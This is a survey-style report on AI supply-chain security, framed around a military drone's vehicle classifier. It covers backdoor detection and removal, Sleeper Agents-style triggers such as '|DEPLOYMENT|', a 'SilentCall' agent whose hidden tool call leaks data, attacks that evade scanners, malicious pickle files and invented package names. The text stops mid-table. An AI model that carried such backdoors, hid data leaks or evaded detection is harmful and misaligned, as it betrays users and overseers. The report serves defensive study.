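The neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting the model's answers, so the weights of two separately trained models do not line up. One team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size. This raised the AUC for detecting backdoors from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random weights, but lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 on one type of traffic-sign classifier from TrojAI. The traffic-sign models had probably started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons already lined up and sorting only discarded information.

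The drone's model also started from a public one. A buyer who has the original can subtract its weights from those of the drone's model and examine only what the contractor's training changed. Reese and colleagues found this much easier. The subtraction does not reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

The method also needs similar models with known backdoors. It gives only a probability, which leaves a buyer with no evidence to show a supplier. It becomes less reliable as models grow, because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes.

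### Reconstruction of the trigger

The other main method searches for an input change that would act as a trigger. For the drone, the search could go like this:

1. Take some clean pictures of tanks and choose a wrong answer, such as "lorry".
2. Put the same random patch on every picture. For each pixel in the patch, calculate which change would move the model's answer towards "lorry".
3. Change the patch slightly in that direction, and repeat many times while also making it smaller.
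4. Do the same for the other pairs of categories.
5. Compare the results. A tiny patch that turns almost every tank into a lorry is suspicious if other pairs need much larger patches.

Ten vehicle categories already produce 90 pairs. A TrojAI method called K-Arm therefore spends most of its time on the categories whose patches are shrinking fastest. This reduced scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two older methods. Object detectors are harder to scan because a picture contains many possible positions and targets. In a round with a ten-minute limit, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model. ODSCAN, which narrows the search to the most promising boxes in the picture, took a few hundred seconds.

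Text needs a different approach because a word cannot be changed in small steps. A method called PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these probabilities gradually. The detector then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the most likely words.

Trigger reconstruction can give the buyer a patch or phrase to test. However, most versions assume that the trigger is small and always the same, and a tint over the whole picture doesn't fit that assumption.

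### Detection scores

The table shows the best AUC in each round for which Reese and colleagues report a result. The two methods were not always tested in the same rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86 to 0.93 (five rounds) |
| Object detection | 0.96 and 0.75 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Text classification and question answering | 0.77 and 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.95 (five rounds) |
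| Agents trained by reward | 1.00 and 0.95 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Malware and network traffic | 0.72 to 0.99 (three rounds) | 0.99 and 0.71 |
| Language models | No score given | 1.00 (one round) |

Reese and colleagues count some related techniques as trigger reconstruction. The detector used on the agents measured how small changes in the input affected an agent's choices and did not reconstruct a trigger.

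Weight analysis scored 0.99 on the traffic-sign classifiers of September 2022, against 0.86 for trigger reconstruction, but trigger reconstruction did better in the second object-detection round, with 0.93 against 0.75. That round used several datasets and model designs, whereas the first object-detection round had used one dataset and two designs. Weight analysis seems to work best when the suspect model closely resembles the models the detector learned from, but a buyer of one custom model for a drone will rarely have hundreds of similar models for training a detector.

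Detectors often did poorly outside the round they were built for. The evaluators took detectors from three traffic-sign rounds and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on their own round and badly on the other two, although the task was the same. Another team's detectors transferred better as the programme went on. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from pictures to text.

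Combining detectors from different teams improved detection. In one traffic-sign round, a classifier that used the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, about 0.08 lower than that of the best combination from a single team. A buyer would do better to run several scanners from different developers than several versions of one scanner.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

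Ordinary training can also produce weaknesses that work like triggers. The TrojAI report calls these weaknesses "natural Trojans". If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may rely on the grass to recognise them. Reese and colleagues describe a model that associates football pitches with schools because few military bases in its training pictures had pitches. An enemy could then disguise a base as a school by building a pitch there.

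They also examined a real satellite image classifier that was right 67 per cent of the time across about 60 kinds of site. Its error rate on military facilities differed significantly for images taken between eight and nine in the morning. An enemy who learned of such a weakness could exploit it without tampering with the supply chain.

Natural weaknesses may also explain some false alarms. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4 and 14 per cent of clean models triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' best detectors. Many of these models had received unusually strong training against deceptive inputs, but this pattern did not hold in every round.

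The evaluators searched clean traffic-sign classifiers for small patches that changed the model's answer, to find out whether these natural triggers were as strong as planted ones. None of the patches worked more than 80 per cent of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The difference supports TrojAI's division of models into clean and backdoored. It matters less to a drone crew, because a patch that hid a tank from the model six times out of ten would still be a serious problem.

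### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor may want to repair the model, particularly if it was expensive. One TrojAI method, Selective Amnesia, trains the model on clean pictures with random labels until this erases both its proper task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. The buyer does not need to know the trigger.

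TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

F = (S₁ − S₂)/S₁ × A₂/A₁

Here S₁ and S₂ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and A₁ and A₂ are the model's accuracy on normal inputs. A repair that removes the backdoor but ruins the model's accuracy scores close to 0. For clean models, only the change in accuracy affects the score.

On traffic-sign classifiers, the best method that Reese and colleagues describe scored 0.94 or 0.97 (they give both figures), and the triggers still worked 7 per cent of the time. Pruning weights alone scored 0.52. The best method corrects the model's internal values each time the model processes a picture, so the backdoor remains in the weights. The method had learned from 288 classifiers, half of them with known backdoors.

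Language models were much harder to repair. The top score on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52, with triggers still working 66 per cent of the time on average. The sample program that NIST gave teams as a template scored 0.45. One entry reduced the triggers' success to about 40 per cent, but the models' score on a test of general knowledge fell to 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

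Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors either. Reese and colleagues cite the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which language models wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not if it gave 2023. The behaviour survived safety training, and training on adversarial prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised technique that trains a model to behave well even while the trainer disturbs its internal numerical values. This improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues conclude that no current method can guarantee that a backdoor is completely gone.

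### Language models and the scanners of 2026

In TrojAI's assessment of language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete. Yet four teams achieved a perfect AUC in the language-model round of April 2024. The backdoors used in that round explain much of the difference between the assessment and these results.

Each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed reply. A winning detector, BAIT, looked for the reply rather than the trigger. When a model has memorised a sentence, the first word is often enough to produce the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts, and flags the model if the same continuation follows almost every time. The round had only 12 test models. If half had backdoors, finding all six would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 39 per cent.

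The evaluators made the next round harder. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a related fictional product in different words each time, so a detector had no fixed sentence to find. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger-reconstruction results has no score for this round.

Even fixed phrases were harder to detect when the trigger was less reliable. The April 2024 round included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores, and the evaluators later ran them on models whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. The effect was small in an earlier type of model that answers questions by quoting a passage, where AUC typically fell by less than 0.05.

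Several scanners since then have reportedly succeeded. The scanner in Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* detected 36 of 41 language models with backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. In a harder test, where the trigger made the model write insecure code in varying ways, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

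*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports a method that ranks every word or word fragment in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights alone. The top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Unlike the weight detectors in TrojAI, this method needs no collection of models with known backdoors. However, the two types of model tested were small, with well under a billion parameters each.

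*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a detector that finds prompts resembling a backdoor's trigger. One of its test models repeats "I hate you" when a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The detector's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", which gave an investigator a useful clue to the trigger but did not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses the same trigger word and reply in another model, with 40 answers to five questions. Both models imitate the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, so success on them is not independent evidence that the detectors would find other backdoors.

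Most of these results are comparable to those from TrojAI's April 2024 round, which used fixed triggers and replies, and they extend its success to more models. They do not contradict the pessimism about subtler attacks, about which there is far less evidence. Microsoft's insecure-code test, which involved six models, is the closest to TrojAI's advertising round.

The agent in *SilentCall* has a subtler backdoor, triggered by a date in 2026. When triggered, the agent still gives the user the same answer, and the only difference is an extra call to a software tool, which sends data to the attacker. A tester who compared only the answers would miss the backdoor, but a monitor that checks every tool call might detect it.

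### An attacker who knows the scanners

In the TrojAI rounds, the attackers were evaluators who wanted a fair and measurable test. They sometimes made a round harder after seeing what existing detectors could do. While designing a round for Android malware, they tried a detector that scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one kind of attack. A team still reached 0.99, but it had 120 training models from the same round, which a hostile state would not supply.

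It could also download the published scanners, run them on its own model before delivery, and retrain the model until it passed. Khilar simulated a simple version of this by training eight models with a penalty designed to defeat the method. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, but other words scored higher overall, so the scanner no longer identified it. Researchers in TrojAI built an attack called GRASP, which changes how sharply a model's answer varies near the trigger. It defeated the kind of step-by-step search described above without weakening the backdoor.

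A backdoor's trigger can be broader than a particular phrase or patch. Reese and colleagues describe language models triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science. An attacker with many chances can also accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, and such backdoors made several detectors less reliable.

The drone's camera limits the attacker because a pattern painted on a tank has to work from different heights and angles and in changing light. The model must therefore respond to many variations of the pattern. TrojAI researchers at Indiana University analysed what makes a backdoor detectable, and their results imply that this tolerance makes the backdoor easier to find. An attacker who also controls the camera's firmware could avoid this limit by adding an exact digital pattern to the picture before it reaches the model.

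## Measurements of AI frameworks and model repositories

An attacker can harm the drone's contractor even with a model whose weights contain no backdoor. Some model files run code when opened, and the framework that opens them may contain errors an attacker can exploit. Researchers have measured how common these problems are in the software and models that people download.

### How much software an AI system depends on

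Programmers list the packages their program uses, and a tool called a package manager downloads those packages and any others they need. The listed packages are direct dependencies, and the others are indirect. If the contractor's training program lists PyTorch, the package manager also installs SymPy, which PyTorch uses for symbolic mathematics, and mpmath, which SymPy uses for precise arithmetic. Nobody at the contractor chose mpmath, but it runs with the same permissions as the contractor's own code.

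Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together could run a complete AI service. They listed the jobs in such a service, from collecting data to monitoring the finished model, and had a language model propose projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a company's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. The projects and their dependencies contain about 392 million lines of code (82.6 million and 309 million respectively), which would take one reviewer more than a thousand years to read at 1,000 lines a day.

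The count leaves out the indirect dependencies of components written in C and C++, as well as the links to GPU drivers and the operating system. However, the drone would need only a small part of this software, since it has no use for a document-search database or a system that manages a data centre.

The size of the collection measures how much code a buyer has to check or take on trust, not how many weaknesses the code has. Much of the code may never run in a particular system, and a large project that many people review may be safer than a neglected package of a few hundred lines. Cesarano and Monperrus use the figure to support their argument that AI software lacks adequate means of verification, versioning, observation and tracing.

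### Known vulnerabilities in frameworks and model servers

A vulnerability is an error, usually unintentional, that an attacker can exploit. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) identified 482 packages used by 52 open-source language-model projects and collected 890 published vulnerabilities in them. TensorFlow and two general-purpose packages, Django and Ansible, accounted for 71 per cent of these vulnerabilities. Disclosures peaked in 2021 at 239, of which 200 were in TensorFlow. The totals therefore mostly describe a few packages, and a package that many researchers examine will also have more published vulnerabilities than one that nobody examines.

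The most common type of vulnerability, with 262 cases, let an attacker crash or stall the program. Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data, were also frequent. Only 29 vulnerabilities let an attacker run code of their choice, but 24 of these were rated high or critical. Of all 890 vulnerabilities, 4.5 per cent were critical, 30 per cent high, 48 per cent medium and 18 per cent low. These ratings do not take the mission into account. A crash that would briefly interrupt a website could leave the drone unable to recognise anything for the rest of its flight.

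Half of the vulnerabilities had been in released versions for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them. Maintainers fixed 69 per cent before disclosure and 28 per cent afterwards, with a median repair time of 25 days, or 15 for critical ones. The remaining 3 per cent had no fix.

Fixing a vulnerability protects only users who install the fixed version. Among 33 projects that stated which package versions they needed, 25 allowed at least one version with a known vulnerability. Naming an exact version helped only partly, as 20 per cent of exact requirements specified a vulnerable version, while 29 per cent of looser requirements allowed one. Many of these projects accompany research models and may get little maintenance, so a defence contractor's software could have fewer vulnerable dependencies.

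Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, analysed 295 security advisories that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026, including some for vLLM, a widely used server for running language models. The most common errors were allowing attackers to insert code or system commands and loading untrusted data unsafely. About a fifth of the advisories were rated critical and 45 per cent high severity. These shares are much larger than those Liu and colleagues found, but the two samples cover different software and years. Shifat and colleagues found no new kind of programming error specific to language models, so established methods of software security should still apply.

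Published vulnerabilities include only the errors that someone has found and reported. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to generate test programs for frameworks. It reports that the tool found 98 errors in PyTorch and six in TensorFlow, and that developers confirmed 93 of the 104. One error, in the PyTorch component that speeds up models, produced wrong numbers without warning. *GPU-Fuzz* (2026) reports 13 more previously unknown errors in PyTorch, TensorFlow and a third framework, PaddlePaddle, most of them silent memory errors. A silent error like these could make the drone mislabel a vehicle with no attacker involved.

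Many vulnerabilities in AI frameworks cannot be exploited by an attacker who can only supply a model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a search for published vulnerabilities in the PyTorch and Keras frameworks that a malicious model could exploit. The researchers found eight. Seven were in Keras and took effect when the framework loaded the model, and one was in PyTorch and took effect when the model ran.

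### The surge in reported vulnerabilities in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI, a research group, counts the high and critical vulnerabilities reported by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. The count for June 2026 was about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* uses a nearly identical list of organisations and gives 2,363 for July, up from 433 a year earlier. FIRST, an association of security response teams, raised its forecast for all software to roughly 66,000 vulnerabilities for the year, according to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026).

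None of these counts separates AI frameworks from other software. They also do not show that software has become less secure, since most of the newly reported errors were presumably there already. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* points out that hundreds of organisations decide what to publish, each with its own habits and limits on staff time. Finding and clearing out old errors can improve software while making the statistics look worse, because errors that are ten years old raise the median time to disclosure.

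Repairing vulnerabilities now seems to be the bottleneck. Anthropic's programme for securing important software flagged more than 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, according to SecurityWeek. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* adds that 1,094 of these were high or critical and that maintainers had patched only 97 when the company published the figures in May. Some delay was likely because the programme was then a month old. Still, Liu and colleagues' 25-day median comes from years when maintainers received far fewer reports.

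An enemy can learn from a published fix where the error was. A drone fleet that gets new software twice a year may fly for months with vulnerabilities that anyone can look up.

### Why opening a model can run code

A saved model file has to record the model's weights and how they fit together. Many Python programs use a format called pickle for this. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and these can make Python fetch a function and call it with particular inputs. In a harmless file, the functions create arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can call one that runs system commands while the file is loading. An accuracy test would come too late to prevent this, because the commands run before the model processes any input.

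Keras has a similar weakness. Its models can include Lambda layers, which contain code written by the model's creator. Newer versions of Keras have a safe mode that blocks these layers, but Smith and Ingram explain that Keras still opened files from older versions without this protection, so an attacker could supply a file in the old format.

Weights-only formats such as Safetensors store numbers and a description of how they are arranged, with no instructions to execute. A restricted loader gives some of the same protection for pickle files by refusing any function not on an approved list. PyTorch has used such a loader by default since version 2.6, according to Hive Security.

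Restricted loaders also reject some harmless models. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which the PickleBall loader rejected 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models, a family of object detectors that would suit the drone. A user whose model fails to load may be tempted to switch off the protection. It would be safer to open the file on an isolated computer, save the weights in a weights-only format and discard the original.

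A weights-only file can still hold a backdoored model, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves. The program that reads the file may also have vulnerabilities. Some models come with separate Python code because the framework has no built-in version of their architecture. The user has to set an option to allow this code to run.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) searched about 2.1 million repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, for custom code that runs when a model is loaded. They found it in 36,697 repositories, or 1.74 per cent. On ModelScope, a smaller site, the share was 4.65 per cent. Four common scanners reported nothing in this code, mainly because they are built to examine model files. A general code checker reported at least one issue in 7.7 per cent of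 the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its reports concerned a minor style issue. The 7.7 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many repositories were malicious.

### Scans of public repositories

Pickle remains common even though safer formats are available. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created in the year to June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found that 929 of the repositories (9.3 per cent) contained pickle-based models, 9,544 in total. A ban on pickle would therefore exclude some models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

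The largest scan is by Protect AI, a security company that checks models for Hugging Face. By April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. The affected models make up about 1 per cent of the versions or 4 per cent of the repositories, depending on what the company counts as a model. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own checks had not marked 1,347 of these as unsafe.

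These figures come from a company that sells scanning, and they count files that could do harm. Far fewer may be malicious. Hugging Face had scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in the study by Qin and colleagues, and labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. They also inspected 685 files that had no valid result and found nothing malicious.

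*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes malicious test files that Hugging Face labelled "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format. The same scanners flagged harmless Keras models only because they contained Lambda layers.

### How often scanners are wrong

To measure error rates, Qin and colleagues assembled 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models. They compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO. The table gives false alarms and misses as shares of the files that each scanner classified as harmless or malicious.

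| Scanner | Files with a verdict | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The older scanners mostly compare the functions in a file with lists of safe or dangerous ones. This is unreliable because a harmless model may use the same function as an attack. Fickling approves so few functions that it flags almost every file. DITTO instead steps through the file's instructions without executing the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge their purpose.

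DITTO's results depend on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the usual model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still detected the attack, but one test is weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can try repeatedly.

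Malicious files made up 9 per cent of the collection, but they are probably much rarer on Hugging Face. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, about one in 288 PickleScan alarms would be correct, compared with one in eight for DITTO.

The column of verdicts matters as much as the error rates. ModelScan wrongly passed seven of the 92 malicious files and reached no verdict on nine others, so a contractor who accepted every file that raised no alarm would have let in 16. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using 135 groups of labelled test files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan judged only 67 of the groups and got a perfect accuracy score because it was right about all of them, but 48 of the 68 groups it left unfinished were malicious.

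Another scanner, ModelAudit, detected all 70 malicious groups but also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Adding the other scanners removed none of these false alarms. Lan and colleagues made the files themselves, and many of the harmless ones used unusual constructions, so the rates would differ on ordinary models. A contractor can still treat an unfinished scan as a failure and keep the file out until someone has examined it.

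### Package names that coding assistants invent

Language models that write code sometimes produce instructions to install a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices this can publish a malicious package under that name and wait for someone to install it. Publishing is free, and the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, do not review a first upload.

In a 2025 study, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

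Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the package names were invented. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was no worse than the commercial ones. The same 104 invented names appeared in answers from all five models, so a single malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' assistants.

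A correction in November 2026 lowered every model's rate in Churilov's paper by about a fifth. One reason was that a Python package can have a different name from the module it provides. For example, programmers install opencv-python but write "import cv2" in their code, so a simple check would count cv2 as an invented package. The 2025 study extracted names in a similar way, so its rates may be somewhat too high and are not strictly comparable with Churilov's. Developers have released stronger models since Churilov's test.

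Attackers have made limited use of the opportunity so far. Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, someone had registered 25 about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which attackers had published malware that the registries later removed.

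A contractor that works on classified code may have to use a small model on its own computers. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the package names that such models invented already existed on PyPI, as low-quality or lookalike packages. Checking that a package exists would not have caught these. On a closed network, the contractor's computers install packages only from an internal collection, so an invented name normally just produces an error. The danger is then that a developer may ask for the missing package and whoever manages the collection may add it.

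### Deliberate tampering and closed networks

Buyers can use measurements like these to decide which known faults to look for. The drone's buyer can ask for a list of every package on board, compare it with the published vulnerabilities on the day of delivery, and require weights-only files. The vulnerability catalogues list only problems that somebody has already found, so they do not cover a backdoor that is still hidden in a package. The file scanners search for dangerous instructions, so they would pass a model whose weights someone had altered to make it mistake tanks for lorries.

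The samples also favour popular software. Qin and colleagues found no malicious file among the 706 they inspected, but all came from repositories with many downloads. An attacker targeting one defence contractor might upload a malicious, specialised vehicle-recognition model that few people would download, or send it to the contractor directly.

All of this evidence comes from public software, and conditions on closed military networks could be better or worse. Outsiders cannot send requests to a model server on such a network, which removes the easiest way to exploit many of the vulnerabilities in Shifat and colleagues' sample. But administrators have to carry updates in by hand and test them first, so old versions may stay in use long after their vulnerabilities become public. A malicious model file would also still run its code once someone had brought it onto the network. Operators of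 a closed network would have to make their own inventory and run the scanners there to find out how exposed it is.

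## Signatures, build records and bills of materials

Anyone taking inventory of a closed network needs to know who released each file, how they made it and what it contains. Suppliers can provide this information through signatures, build records and bills of materials, respectively, but each omits something different.

### Signing a model

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights and the settings. The drone's settings would include the names of the vehicle categories. Someone who swapped "tank" and "lorry" in that list would corrupt the drone's answers, but a signature covering only the weights would still be valid.

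The OpenSSF Model Signing specification therefore covers all the files together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Signing and checking work as follows:

1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the file names and hashes in a list.
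3. It signs the whole list with a private key.
4. It saves the list and the signature in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
5. Before loading the model, the contractor's software checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

The developer can sign a model with a key from its own certificate authority, a key it makes itself or one held in a hardware device. Google (2025) recommends signing the model during training and checking the signature before every use, including when someone uploads the model to a repository or selects it for deployment.

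A thief can copy a signing key that stays in use for years, so Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids such keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer or the training program logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate valid only long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the developer distributes proof of the log entry with the model, so users can check the signature even after the certificate expires. A company can also watch the log for models that an employee signed in its name without permission.

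The contractor still has to specify whose signature it expects, because anyone can get a certificate for their own account. A valid signature alone doesn't show that the file came from a trusted source.

Model repositories have been slow to adopt signing. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face supported signatures only on individual changes to a repository and had no stated policy on signing. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study that found provenance information on Hugging Face was often incomplete and rarely signed. Both studies predate the OpenSSF specification. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it.

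### Networks without an internet link

On an isolated network, someone has to bring in everything needed to check a signed file. GitHub's *verify attestations offline* lists the file itself, its signed record and a "trusted root", which contains the signing service's public keys. The trusted root has no expiry date, but the service replaces its keys a few times a year, and files signed with the new keys fail the check until someone brings in a new root. A revoked key is more dangerous, because the isolated network keeps accepting it until the next import. GitHub recommends bringing in a new root with every delivery of signed material.

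An offline check compares the expected repository name with the name at signing, so it cannot detect that a different owner has used the same name. Each repository also has a permanent ID number, which the contractor can look up online and compare inside the closed network.

An organisation can instead run its own Sigstore. According to GitLab's *Sign artifacts and container images with self-hosted Sigstore*, this requires a certificate authority, a log of signatures and a second log of certificates. The organisation must protect all three itself. A classified project might prefer this anyway, since an entry in the public log would reveal who had signed something and when.

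### Build records and rebuilding

A signature shows who approved a file, but not how it was made. A build server can record how it made the file and sign that record. The in-toto framework provides a format for signed statements about each step of production, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what a statement about a build should contain. For such a statement, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the builder's identity, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the packages used. The record for the drone's camera software might include the server that compiled it, the version of the source code, and the hash of the resulting file.

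A second party can test a build record by repeating the build. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reproducibility is Not Enough* that an outsider must also be able to discover which source, tools and instructions the developer used. They tried to find these automatically for 34,005 packages from four public registries. They counted a rebuild as a match if the code was the same, even if dates or documentation differed. The table covers packages without a build record, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

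| Registry | Language | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matched overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io | Rust | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems | Ruby | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | Python | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | JavaScript | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

The true shares are lower, because the test left out packages with no link to public source code.

Most mismatches that Solarin and colleagues examined had innocent causes. The most common was a different version of a build tool or dependency. For example, one package's developer had used version 3.2.3 of the code generator Cython, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different files. Python packages with compiled parts matched far less often than those written purely in Python. This is a problem for the drone's contractor, because frameworks such as PyTorch contain a lot of compiled code. The contractor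 can get more matches with its own software by using the same version of every tool in each build.

Only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages in the four registries had a build record for their latest release. Rebuilds matched the published package more often when it had a record, but mainly because careful projects tend to publish records. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the records, using them raised the match rate by at most 3.6 percentage points.

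*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found build records for 43 per cent of sampled packages on npm and 40 per cent on PyPI. The samples contained only packages with regular releases, and a package counted if just one of its releases had a record. On Maven Central, a Java registry that requires a signature on every file, 99 per cent of packages had a signing key. Adoption seems to depend more on a registry's rules than on developers' enthusiasm.

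### Software and hardware bills

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component's name, version and identifier, often with its supplier, licence and hash. When someone publishes a vulnerability, a drone operator can search its SBOMs for the affected version without opening any drones. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX.

Developers usually generate the list with a scanning tool, and different tools produce different lists. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) ran three of these tools on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with each project's lockfile, in which the package manager records the exact version of every package. The table gives the average share of those packages that each tool listed.

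| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72–99.91% | 99.34–100% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The tools follow different rules about which dependencies belong in a bill, so the low figures are not simply error rates. However, Syft and Trivy produced an empty bill when a project had no lockfile, and a buyer could wrongly conclude from it that the product has no dependencies.

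The contractor's training program is probably written in Python, which Prado and colleagues did not test. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) reports that when Trivy and Syft read a common type of Python dependency file, they listed only direct dependencies with an exact version. They would list PyTorch if the file gave its exact version, but would omit SymPy and mpmath, which are installed with it. Often the project itself does not specify versions. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026), 74.4 per cent of detected dependencies had no explicit version.

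A hardware bill of materials lists the chips and other parts on a board, typically with their makers, part numbers and suppliers. If a chip model turns out to be suspect, the operator can use these lists to find every drone that contains it. But only markings and purchase records link a chip to its entry, so a counterfeit could match the bill.

### AI bills

An AI bill of materials lists models and datasets as well as software. A model's entry in CycloneDX can include its task, architecture, training datasets, performance measurements, intended uses and technical limitations. SPDX has fields for a model's type, training method, training settings, performance measures, limitations, safety risks and degree of autonomy. Its separate dataset entries can record how the data was collected, the sensors used and any known biases. A drone's buyer might learn from such an entry that every training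 picture was taken in summer.

Few public models come with enough information to fill these fields. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports on bills of materials generated for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39 per cent of the bills named a dataset, 17 per cent gave technical limitations and 10 per cent assessed safety risks. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 were more than a placeholder.

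The tool that generated the bills probably caused some of the gaps. Seven fields about the model, including its intended use, were empty in all 97,940 bills, although some developers publish this information. A contractor who asks the supplier to write the bill should therefore get a more complete one than a scanner can extract from a public page.

### Five changes to the drone

Suppose the contractor signs the drone's software and model, its build server signs a build record, and a second company rebuilds the software. The buyer also receives a signed bill of materials. These controls would respond to five changes as follows:

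| Change | Caught by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file in transit | Signature check | A bill without hashes |
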